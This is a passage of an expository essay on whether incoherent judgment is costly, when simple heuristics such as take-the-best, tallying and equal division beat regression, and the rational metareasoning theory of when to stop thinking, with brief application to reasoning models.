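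The evidence is mixed on whether people learn to be more coherent when nobody exploits them directly. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. Cox and Grether (1996) found that preference reversals dropped substantially over five rounds of an auction. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money, and Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

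Arkes and colleagues concede that the two betting studies come closest to showing a cost, but object that neither tested whether the mistake would persist under arbitrage. That test is demanding, because anyone who bets on two things both happening, when a bet on just one of them offers the same prize, gives up some chance of winning even if no opponent exploits the mistake.

Incoherence can also harm someone other than the person reasoning. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) had 27 legal professionals and 127 law students judge two realistic rape cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the traces. Some saw the test's accuracy as conditional probabilities, while others saw the same information as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source. With probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students voted to convict, compared with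 32% and 33% with counts. Arkes and colleagues use the study to argue that courts should present evidence in one consistent format. It is also a good example of harmful incoherence, because a defendant could go to prison or go free depending on how an expert phrased the same facts.

### Inconsistent people who did well

If incoherence did people much harm, we might expect coherent people to hold more accurate beliefs and earn more money. Arkes and colleagues knew of one study on accuracy and one on earnings, and neither supports this expectation.

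Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer examined whether people with more consistent beliefs also have more accurate ones. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how often the blood test for it gives the right result for men with and without the disease, and how likely a man with a given result is to have it. Bayes' rule relates these numbers, so the researchers could check whether each person's estimates were consistent, and they could measure accuracy by comparing the estimates with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

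This result is striking, but it comes from one topic and one unusual group. Economists probably know how to make such numbers consistent, whatever they know about prostate cancer. With 125 people, the study could also easily have missed a true correlation of 0.15.

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 choice problems and measured in three ways whether their preferences stayed consistent over time. People who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than people who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, success in school, and demographic factors such as household income.

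This result is hard to interpret because earning more isn't the same as getting what you want. Someone who always takes a smaller sum today over a larger one next month is consistent, but earns less than someone who wavers and sometimes waits. If the first person really wants the money today, they haven't made a mistake. But the result counts against the common assumption that inconsistent people end up with less money.

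### When good behaviour looks inconsistent

Arkes and colleagues also describe cases where a sensible rule of behaviour leads to incoherent choices. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest at a dinner party is passed a fruit basket with one apple left and takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. This breaks a standard consistency condition, which forbids an extra option (the second apple) from reversing a choice between the original two (the first apple or nothing). Yet the guest follows the same rule in both cases, which is not to take the last piece before everyone has had some.

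The second case is a test of logic in which Gigerenzer and Hug (1992) gave people a workplace rule: if you work on a weekend, you get a weekday off. Each of four cards stood for an employee, with weekend work on one side and days off on the other. The visible sides read "worked on the weekend", "did not work on the weekend", "did get a day off" and "did not get a day off". Participants had to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation.

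The rule is broken only by someone who worked on the weekend and got no day off, so the right cards are "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". Of the people asked to imagine being an employee, 75% chose these two, but a large majority of those asked to imagine being the employer chose the other two. The "employers" were looking for someone who took a day off without working on the weekend, which the rule as stated allows. Their choice is a logical mistake, but it is a good way for an employer to avoid being cheated. They may also have understood the rule to mean that only weekend workers get a day off, in which case they chose the right cards.

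The third case is the hardest to explain away. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) modelled an animal that has to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 units, and starves if it reaches zero. In each period it feeds in one of two patches, and the researchers compared its best choices for three different patches:

| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units of energy | Chance of death from a predator |
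|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal is most likely to survive if its choices form a cycle, with B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. C is better than B because it has more food for the same risk. The other two choices depend on the future, because the animal will have the same two patches to choose from later.

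In patch A, the animal finds as much energy on average as it uses. Its reserves rise and fall, and sooner or later they run low. If the other patch is C, the animal gains half a unit per period there on average and can recover quickly, so it can safely stay in A until its reserves fall below 15. If the other patch is B, it gains only a tenth of a unit per period on average and recovers slowly, so it has to use B even when its reserves are fairly high.

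Arkes and colleagues emphasise the animal's reserves, which the transitivity axiom leaves out. The reserves do determine whether there is a cycle, but the cycle also appears at a single level of reserves, such as 25, because each pair of patches gives the animal a different future. For the same reason, nobody could exploit the animal by offering it all three patches for the whole winter. It would never use B, because C is better, and would choose between A and C according to its reserves.

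*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* describes a related model, in which an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can choose intransitively because an option available now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return. In both models, the animal treats the options available now as information about which ones will be available later.

### Relabelling the options

Defenders of coherence reply that the inconsistency in these examples disappears once we describe the options in full. Taking the last apple is different from taking one of two, so the guest isn't choosing between the same things twice. Likewise, feeding in A with C available for emergencies is a different option from feeding in A with only B to fall back on.

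This reply seems right about the guest and the animal, but it has a drawback, which Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) illustrate with fruit in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* Suppose someone chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday. If we ignore the dates, these choices are inconsistent, and anyone who likes a varied diet is irrational. We can make the choices consistent by treating an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as different goods, but then no choice made on Monday could ever conflict with one made on Tuesday, and the theory rules out almost nothing.

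A defender could allow a new label only when the difference gives the person a reason to care. Manners would qualify, and so would the animal's future food supply. Someone whose choice between two medical treatments depends on whether the doctor mentions the survival rate or the death rate would still be inconsistent, because the wording doesn't change the treatments. With this restriction, the theory still rules out some patterns of choice, but someone has to judge which differences matter, and the axioms provide no basis for that judgment. Sen similarly argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

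Relabelling works less well for another of Berg and Gigerenzer's examples, adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper prefers item a to b and b to c, but doesn't have time to read a long catalogue, so he compares only the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue starts with c and ends with b, he takes b, even though a is on the second page. If the same items appear with a first and c last, he takes a. His choices depend on the order of the pages, which he doesn't care about.

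In this case the inconsistency does hurt him, because he sometimes gets a worse item than he could have had. Whether the rule is still a good one depends on how much better a is than b and how much his time is worth, so we can't judge it by coherence alone.

### Too many beliefs to check

Arkes and colleagues also argue that complete consistency is unattainable. They imagine someone who knows 150 people, roughly the size of early human groups according to some anthropologists, and has 20 beliefs about each. With n beliefs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 3,000 beliefs make 4,498,500 pairs. Checking them all at one second per pair would take about 156 eight-hour working days.

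The problem is even larger than this number suggests, because checking pairs misses some conflicts. Three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. For example, someone might believe that Ann or Bob has the key, that Ann doesn't have it, and that Bob doesn't have it. The number of possible groups of beliefs doubles with every belief added, so checking every group soon becomes infeasible.

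Some methods can often avoid checking every group, but no known method is fast in every case. Calculating probabilities in a network of related beliefs is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard in general.

This is a good argument against demanding that people be completely coherent, but a much weaker defence of any particular inconsistency. It doesn't take 156 days to notice that a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain add up to more than 100%. So how much we should blame a person for an inconsistency seems to depend partly on how hard it is to spot.

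Arkes and colleagues add that people with several goals may have to be inconsistent on one of them. They describe Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia who explained the benefits and harms of prostate screening to a patient, as the guidelines recommended. The patient declined the test and later died of prostate cancer. His family sued, and the doctor's residency programme had to pay $1 million. Merenstein eventually decided to recommend the test to every male patient, although he didn't think it was in their interest.

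This is a real dilemma, but it doesn't seem to involve incoherence. Expected utility theory allows people to have several goals, as long as they trade them off consistently. A doctor who gave the same weight to avoiding lawsuits in every decision would be coherent, even if we thought the weight was too high.

### Are coherent judges more accurate?

The best evidence that coherence is useful comes from research on combining people's judgments. Early studies by George Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that these studies were too small to detect one. They also point out that Wright's measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the measure of accuracy didn't. Several later studies did find a correlation. In a large geopolitical forecasting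 tournament, the most accurate 2% of forecasters did better than the others on tests of logical coherence.

Collins and colleagues asked whether giving more weight to coherent people makes a group's average more accurate. They reanalysed an experiment in which 58 psychology students had judged statements on 60 topics. For example, they estimated the probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

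The method first moves each person's numbers to the nearest coherent set. The distance moved measures that person's incoherence, and people whose numbers move farther get less weight. The group's answer is the weighted average of the corrected numbers.

Suppose one student answers 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0. These answers are coherent, so the distance is zero and the weight is 1. Another student answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The first two add up to 1.1, which is 0.3 more than the third, so the nearest coherent set is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Each number moves by 0.1, so the distance is √0.03, or about 0.17. One formula that Collins and colleagues tested sets the weight at e^(−10 × distance), which is about 0.18 for this student. For Armstrong, the ordinary average of the corrected numbers is 0.70, while the weighted average is 0.84, which is closer to the truth.

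In the best case, weighting by coherence reduced the average error on these questions by 21.4%, compared with an equally weighted average. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people had worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. The best reduction in those experiments was 38.0%. Both figures are the best of many combinations of formula, group size and strength of weighting, so someone using the method on new questions should expect a smaller reduction.

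The improvement comes from giving more weight to people who turn out to know more, not from correcting each person's numbers, because Collins and colleagues corrected them in both averages. Coherence identifies these people for a different reason in each task. In the turtle task, Bayes' rule determined the right answers, so people who used it properly were both coherent and accurate, and the two measured nearly the same skill. On the moon question, someone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 1, 0 and 1, which is coherent even if they have never thought about the rules of probability.

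The effect of question order supports this explanation. Some students saw all the statements on a topic together, while others saw them separated by statements on other topics. Weighting by coherence worked better when the statements were separated. A student who sees related statements together can make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. This is much harder when the statements are separated, but a student who knows the answer will still be coherent.

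Coherent answers can also be inaccurate. In the turtle task, four people answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent but was quite inaccurate. When coherence was weighted most strongly, larger groups sometimes did slightly worse because they were more likely to include one of these four. Confident people who are wrong cause the same problem. If the coherent student in our example had been sure of Aldrin and answered 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the ordinary average for Armstrong would have been 0.30 and the weighted average only 0.16.

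Collins and colleagues then tried weighting people by how coherent they had been on other questions. For general knowledge, this helped much less than using coherence on the question itself, and it made almost no difference when related statements appeared together. It worked better in the turtle task, though still less well than using coherence on the question itself. A person's coherence about the moon landing is therefore some evidence of whether they know who landed first, but little evidence of what else they know.

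This may also explain why the economists' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. They were estimating rates and probabilities, not facts an expert could be certain of, so knowledge wouldn't automatically have made them coherent. Training in statistics could have made them coherent without any medical knowledge.

People's incoherence is a useful warning sign on some questions, and it can do real damage when the framing of the evidence sways a verdict or a medical decision. But nobody has shown that incoherent people generally do worse in life, and in the few experiments designed to exploit them, most participants soon learned to avoid the losses.

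## When do simple rules beat methods that use all the information?

People whose judgments are incoherent don't generally seem to do worse in life, but that is a fairly weak defence of the rules they use. Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the bolder claim that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information, even when the heuristic saves no time or effort. Whether it is more accurate depends on the environment, and researchers have spent about thirty years working out which environments suit which rules.

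### Three ways to compare two cities

Much of the research uses a task in which a person decides which of two things scores higher on some measure, using yes-or-no facts called cues. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) used the populations of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and nine cues. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is larger, among all pairs in which only one city has it. Having a football team in the top league has a validity of 87%.

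These are the cues for Dortmund and Düsseldorf, in order of validity:

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
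| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | yes | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

Take-the-best consists of a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. It searches the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and chooses the city that cue favours. Here the third cue is the first to separate the cities, so take-the-best picks Dortmund and ignores the remaining six cues.

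Tallying counts the yeses. Each city has five, so someone who tallies has to guess. A weighted sum adds up the validities of the yeses. The three yeses the cities share add 2.40 to each total. Dortmund gets another 0.87 + 0.56, for a total of 3.83, and Düsseldorf gets another 0.77 + 0.75, for a total of 3.92, so the weighted sum picks Düsseldorf. Dortmund was larger, with 599,055 people against 575,794, so only take-the-best gets this pair right.

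One pair proves very little. Take-the-best also wrongly picks Dortmund over Essen, which had no top-league team but was larger, with 626,973 people. The weighted sum makes the same mistake, and tallying produces another tie.

### Recognition and equal division

Goldstein and Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic needs even less information. A person who recognises only one of two things judges that one to be higher on some measure, such as city size. This works when people tend to hear more about things that score high on the measure. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the German cities they recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons.

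A person who knows less can be more accurate when using the recognition heuristic. Suppose a student is asked which of two German cities is larger. She has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs she recognises exactly one city, and she gets 80% of those right by choosing it. She guesses on the rest and gets 50% right, which makes 65% overall. If she had heard of every city, she could never use the heuristic and would score 50% by guessing. Gigerenzer calls this a less-is-more effect, meaning that beyond some point more information makes a person less accurate.

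The calculation, like Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation, assumes that recognition stays 80% reliable however many names she learns. A real student might learn the names in an order that makes recognition more or less reliable. There is some evidence from real people, though. American and German students each did slightly better on the other country's cities than on their own.

The evidence from investing is thinner. Borges and colleagues asked people in Germany and the United States which companies they recognised and built share portfolios from the answers. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports that these portfolios matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers. But the blogger Jason Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, notes that the American shares chosen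 because Americans recognised them did worse than the market. The researchers also acknowledged that this was a single experiment in a rising market.

Equal division, also called 1/N, has a better record. An investor puts the same amount of money into each of N assets, without estimating anything about them. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to choose an optimal portfolio, used equal division for his own retirement savings. His optimal method needs estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets.

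DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared splitting money equally among the available assets with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems. The models used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month, repeating this each month. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report that equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on certainty-equivalent return, the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It ranked second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which compares extra return with variability. None of the models consistently earned more. DeMiguel and his co-authors calculated that, for 25 assets with returns like those of American shares, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal division.

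Equal division still depends on someone making a sensible list of assets. An investor whose list has 24 technology companies and one bond fund will put 96% of the money in technology.

### The contests with regression

Researchers usually compare take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method for finding the cue weights that best fit a set of data, accounting for overlap between cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two on the German cities, using simulated people who varied in how many cities they recognised and how many facts they knew about them.

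Across all these levels of knowledge, take-the-best and the weighted sum each got an average of 65.8% of the pairs right, regression got 65.7% and tallying got 65.6%. The four methods were about equally accurate, but take-the-best looked up an average of only 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair.

Two other methods did worse, at about 62%. They counted a "no" against a city, so they sometimes ranked a city the person had never heard of above a familiar one with many noes. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these methods apply the recognition heuristic first, so their poor results are evidence for using recognition, not for relying on one reason.

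A bigger weakness is that the methods learned from the same cities they had to judge. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and homelessness, with between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from half of the objects and then judged pairs from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages, which include a rule called Minimalist that works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order:

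| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the training data best but came third in predicting new data. Before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

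The comparison may have been a little unfair to regression. For homelessness, the researchers turned measurements such as temperature and unemployment into yes-or-no cues by asking whether each city was above or below the median, which discarded detail that regression could have used. On the other hand, ten of the 20 data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the researchers are unlikely to have chosen them to make regression look bad.

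### Bias, variance and noise

It seems odd that a method could do worse by using more information. The explanation comes from a standard result in statistics about the average squared error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method is trained on many samples from the same environment, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

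Suppose the true weight of a cue is 1.3. Tallying always gives the cue a weight of 1, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is zero. Another method estimates the weight without bias by averaging noisy observations, each with a variance of 4. With 10 observations, the variance of this estimate is 4/10 = 0.40, so averaging does much worse than tallying, but with 100 observations the variance falls to 0.04 and averaging does better. The two methods are equal at about 44 observations.

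Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing flexibility to 30-day samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. In an artificial example where they knew the true curve, a curve too simple to match it predicted better than a very flexible one that could have matched it exactly.

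Simplicity doesn't always reduce variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared take-the-best with a more careful version, which recalculates how useful each remaining cue is after allowing for the cues already checked. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another, even though it had no bias in the second. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both cases. Ignoring the connections between cues usually works well in natural data, but it can fail.

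The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a method's variance, which also depends on how much data the method gets and how it learns from them. So modern neural networks can predict new cases well despite having enormous numbers of parameters.

### Stronger opponents

Chater and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with four methods stronger than regression: a small neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to old ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but it lost when they learned from more.

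Brighton objected in 2006 that Chater's team had favoured methods that memorise by testing on all the cities, including those the methods had learned from. The objection is a good one, because a method that recalls answers it has already seen isn't predicting them. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat its rivals at every sample size, and he found similar results across most of 20 data sets.

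Take-the-best was less accurate than a Bayesian network, a program that estimates how the cues depend on each other and applies the rules of probability. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, report that its average accuracy across the 20 problems was within three percentage points of the network's. Naive Bayes, which treats the cues as independent once the answer is known, scored between the two. The network needed days of computing, but it was the better choice for anyone who cared only about accuracy.

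*Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) reports a larger comparison on 63 natural data sets. When the methods had very few examples to learn from, tallying did much better than the alternatives. This fits the bias and variance explanation, because tallying only has to learn which direction each cue points.

Managers often assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for nine months won't come back. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) found that this simple rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model of buying habits.

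### Which environments suit which rules

Suppose four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours city A and the other three favour city B, A wins by 8 to 7. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues can never outweigh the first cue on which the cities differ, and take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, B would win by 6 to 4, but take-the-best would still choose A.

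Psychologists call weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 noncompensatory. Gigerenzer and colleagues found them in 4 of the 20 problems. Such weights explain why take-the-best can match a weighted sum but not why it would beat one, because two methods that always agree are equally accurate. Take-the-best can beat regression only when regression gets the weights wrong, which is most likely with small, noisy samples.

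If one city is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one, take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum with positive weights will all choose it. In a study of 51 natural environments, Şimşek (2013) found that such pairs are common, which also helps explain why these methods' scores are so close.

The number of cues also matters. Telling eight objects apart takes at least three yes-or-no cues, because three cues allow 2³ = 8 patterns of answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than this minimum. They counted every possible case and found that take-the-best beats tallying in most small environments with scarce information. At the other extreme, if someone could consult every possible cue that is right more often than not but sometimes wrong, tallying would never make a mistake, because the errors of individual cues would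 cancel out.

| Rule | Suits environments where | Does badly where |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | a few cues matter far more than the rest, or the cues largely repeat each other | many cues of similar importance carry separate information |
| Tallying | the outcome is hard to predict, there are at most about ten examples per cue, and the cues overlap | one cue deserves far more weight than the others |
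| Recognition | people hear more about things that score high | fame has little to do with the measure, or the person knows something more useful |
| Equal division | there are many assets and a short or noisy history | long, stable records show that some assets are better |
| Regression and more flexible methods | samples are large and noise is low | samples are small and noisy |

Overlap between cues helps both take-the-best and tallying. When the cues carry mostly the same information, it makes little difference whether a person follows the best one or counts them all.

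### Heuristics as very stubborn Bayesians

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that people should use all the evidence they have when estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good argued that it is irrational to have observations and not use them. Gigerenzer and Brighton treat less-is-more effects as a challenge to this view. But regression is only one way to use all the evidence, and a person can take a fact into account without giving it much weight.

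Parpart, Jones and Love make this objection precise in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). A prior is what a Bayesian believes before seeing the data, and the stronger it is, the more data it takes to change it. They prove that Bayesian inference turns into tallying or take-the-best as certain priors become infinitely strong. For tallying, the prior is in effect that all cues deserve the same weight. No amount of data can change this if the prior is infinitely strong, while a prior of zero strength gives ordinary regression. Across all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did best.

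The cue with a true weight of 1.3 shows why. With 10 observations, the fixed weight of 1 had an error of 0.09 and the weight estimated from the data had an error of 0.40. A mixture of 82% fixed weight and 18% estimated weight has an error of 0.82² × 0.09 + 0.18² × 0.40, or about 0.07, which is lower than either. So ignoring the data completely was a small mistake.

A half-and-half mixture has an error of about 0.12, which is worse than ignoring the data. To benefit from the data, a person needs to know roughly how much to trust them, and someone with only ten observations may not. Parpart and her co-authors also set aside the question of how much computing a mind can do. Still, their result seems to count against the strongest version of the less-is-more claim. Heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment, and throwing information away has no special value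 in itself. Supporters of ecological rationality can accept most of this, since the fit between rule and environment was always their main idea.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, derives take-the-best in a different way. In this model, a reasoner doesn't know how reliable their own evidence is. If extreme values of that reliability are likely enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of cues, and under a further condition this policy makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best. The proof depends on an objective that penalizes the reasoner for becoming committed to a view of how reliable the evidence is, and someone who cared only about accuracy would have no obvious reason to accept that penalty.

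Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory on seven language models. On questions with this kind of uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, making the models reason for longer reduced accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. This fits the theory, but longer reasoning could also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to take-the-best.

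### How does anyone know which rule to use?

If each rule suits only some environments, a person has to choose between rules, and choosing well could be harder than the original problem. Gigerenzer and Goldstein admit that they can't know in advance "which small variations will succeed in our bumpy real-world environment".

One reply is that people learn from feedback. Rieskamp and Otto (2002) asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. Before participants got any feedback, about 30% of their choices agreed with take-the-best. Rieskamp and Otto then began telling them the right answers. Use of take-the-best rose in the group for which it was right about 90% of the time, and fell in the group for which a weighted sum was right that often.

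The experiment shows that people can adapt without anyone telling them which rule to use. But the participants got quick feedback on many similar decisions, whereas heuristics have their biggest advantage when there is little data. Someone with too few examples to estimate the cue weights may also have too few to learn which rule works best.

What a person remembers sometimes limits which rules they can use. A person who recognises both cities can't use the recognition heuristic, and a person who knows nothing else about them can't use take-the-best. Someone else may also have found a good rule already. Doctors can sort heart attack patients into high and low risk with three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat, and this is more accurate than some statistical methods that use up to 19 measurements. Leo Breiman and his colleagues found these questions by running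 a computer program on patient records, so the quality of a doctor's quick decision depends on that slower analysis.

People may also not switch between separate rules at all. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes theories of how people choose, tests them in online experiments and revises the ones that fail. After ten experiments with 250 people in total, one of the system's two final theories was a weighted sum with an adjustable exponent on the validities.

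Suppose three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0, every weight is 1, which is tallying. With an exponent of 1, the weights are the validities themselves. With an exponent of 5, they are about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.17. The first is larger than the other two combined, and the second is larger than the third, so the weighted sum makes the same choices as take-the-best. On this theory, a person adjusts one number instead of picking a rule. On the system's other final theory, people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum, so the experiments haven't settled which theory is right. On either theory, the person still has to find a setting that suits the environment.

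### What counts as the environment?

The validity of a cue depends on which cases we include. Having a top-league football team has a validity of 87% among all 83 German cities. Among the ten largest, it correctly picks the larger city in only 10 of the 21 pairs where it applies, or 48%, slightly worse than chance. This is mainly because Berlin, by far the largest city, had no top-league team. A person who relied on this cue would seem to reason well if tested on all 83 cities, but badly if tested on only the ten largest. The theory doesn't specify which test is right for that person, and the right test for a language model is even harder to determine.

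The order of the questions can also affect how well a simple rule performs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a rule called Take The Last, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. In an early run, it beat every other method by about 10 percentage points. They then noticed that they had presented the pairs of cities in a systematic order, starting with the largest city against all the others, so a cue that had just favoured the largest city was likely to favour it again. When they shuffled the pairs, the advantage disappeared. Take The Last suited the first environment because of an order they had introduced by accident when they wrote the test.

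Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules should also cope well when environments change, because the most important cues tend to stay important while minor ones come and go. This is plausible, but the contest on 20 problems doesn't test it. The researchers split each set of objects at random, so the new cases came from the same environment as the old ones. The portfolio study is better evidence, since its methods always had to predict a later month. Equal division has an advantage there because it uses no past data that could go out of date. A rule that relies on one cue, however, could be very fragile if that cue stopped working.

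### Is it a rival norm?

In *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay argue that none of these results threatens the classical rules of logic and probability, because researchers use those rules to score the heuristics and explain why they work. Boudry and his co-authors imagine an engineer who builds robots to survive on a distant planet. If she knows the planet well, she may give them very simple rules, and the robots will do well without understanding why. Her own reasoning would still rely on ordinary statistics. They say that evolution equipped us with simple rules much as the engineer equips her robots.

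This seems right about the contests. A coherent person who had read the research and wanted to predict city sizes from a small sample could choose take-the-best because she expected it to be more accurate. Her choice would be rational under expected utility theory. Much of ecological rationality is therefore an account of which methods are accurate, and good evidence supports that account.

However, the engineer knows the planet, an advantage most people lack. Telling people to be coherent doesn't help them much when they don't know what to expect, because they could be coherent and still start from a terrible prior. Research on heuristics at least offers them a rule that has worked well in similar cases.

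There is also disagreement about how to judge a successful method that produces inconsistent answers. Take-the-best's choices can't form a cycle if the person knows all the cue values, because it ranks cities the way a dictionary ranks words, by the first place where they differ. Minimalist can judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, because it may use a different cue each time. It still got 65% of new pairs right on the 20 problems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that the classical norms are "not necessary for good inference in real environments", and Minimalist does show that a method can be fairly accurate without guaranteeing consistency.

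But at least one answer in any such cycle must be wrong, since three cities can't each be larger than the next. The cycle fails on both coherence and accuracy, and the only question is whether avoiding it is worth the effort. The contests can't show that accuracy is all that matters, because the researchers chose it as the measure of success before they began.

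## What is rational when thinking is costly, and do reasoning models meet that standard?

A more careful method is worth using if it improves the answer enough to justify the extra time and effort. Some heuristics beat more thorough methods even when time and effort don't matter, but a quick method is often a little less accurate, so a reasoner has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The theory of how to make that decision applies both to people and to reasoning models, whose thinking is easy to measure by counting tokens.

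### When to stop thinking

The theory starts from the value of computation, which is the expected gain from one more step of thinking minus the cost of that step. A reasoner should keep taking the step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then act. The usual source is Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

Suppose a student is working on a question worth 10 points, and each step takes time worth 0.5 points to her.

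| Steps taken | Chance of a correct answer | Expected points | Cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.4 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 85% | 8.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

She should stop after the second step, because the third would add 0.4 points and subtract 0.5. Her chance of being wrong is then 20% instead of 15%, but by this standard stopping isn't a mistake.

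A step of thinking has a positive value only if it might change what the reasoner does. For example, a traveller can take a train worth 6 to her, or a bus worth 10 if it makes its connection and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks the chances are even, so the bus is worth 5 on average and she would take the train. She could work out from a complicated timetable whether the bus connects. Half the time she would find that it does and get 10, and otherwise she would take the train and get 6, for an average of 8. Working it out is therefore worth 2, minus the effort it takes. If the train were worth 11, she would take it whatever the timetable showed, so studying it would gain her nothing.

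De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the general formula for a computation c and a current state of belief b:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max over a′ of E(U(a′) given b′) − max over a of E(U(a) given b) ] − cost(c)

Here b′ is the reasoner's belief after the computation. That belief isn't known in advance, so the outer E averages over the possible values of b′. For the traveller, the first term inside the brackets is 10 or 6 and the second is 6.

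Looking only one step ahead can be a mistake. Suppose the student's chance of being right stayed at 70% after the second step and then jumped to 95% after the third. The second step would look worthless, but the two steps together would add 2.5 points for a cost of 1. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a formulation that handles such cases by treating thinking as a series of moves in which every computation has a cost and the only reward comes from stopping and acting. The best policy takes account of what each computation makes possible later. Finding that policy can be very hard, and the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson have suggested that in practice people compare only the immediate gain with the immediate cost.

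### Judging methods instead of answers

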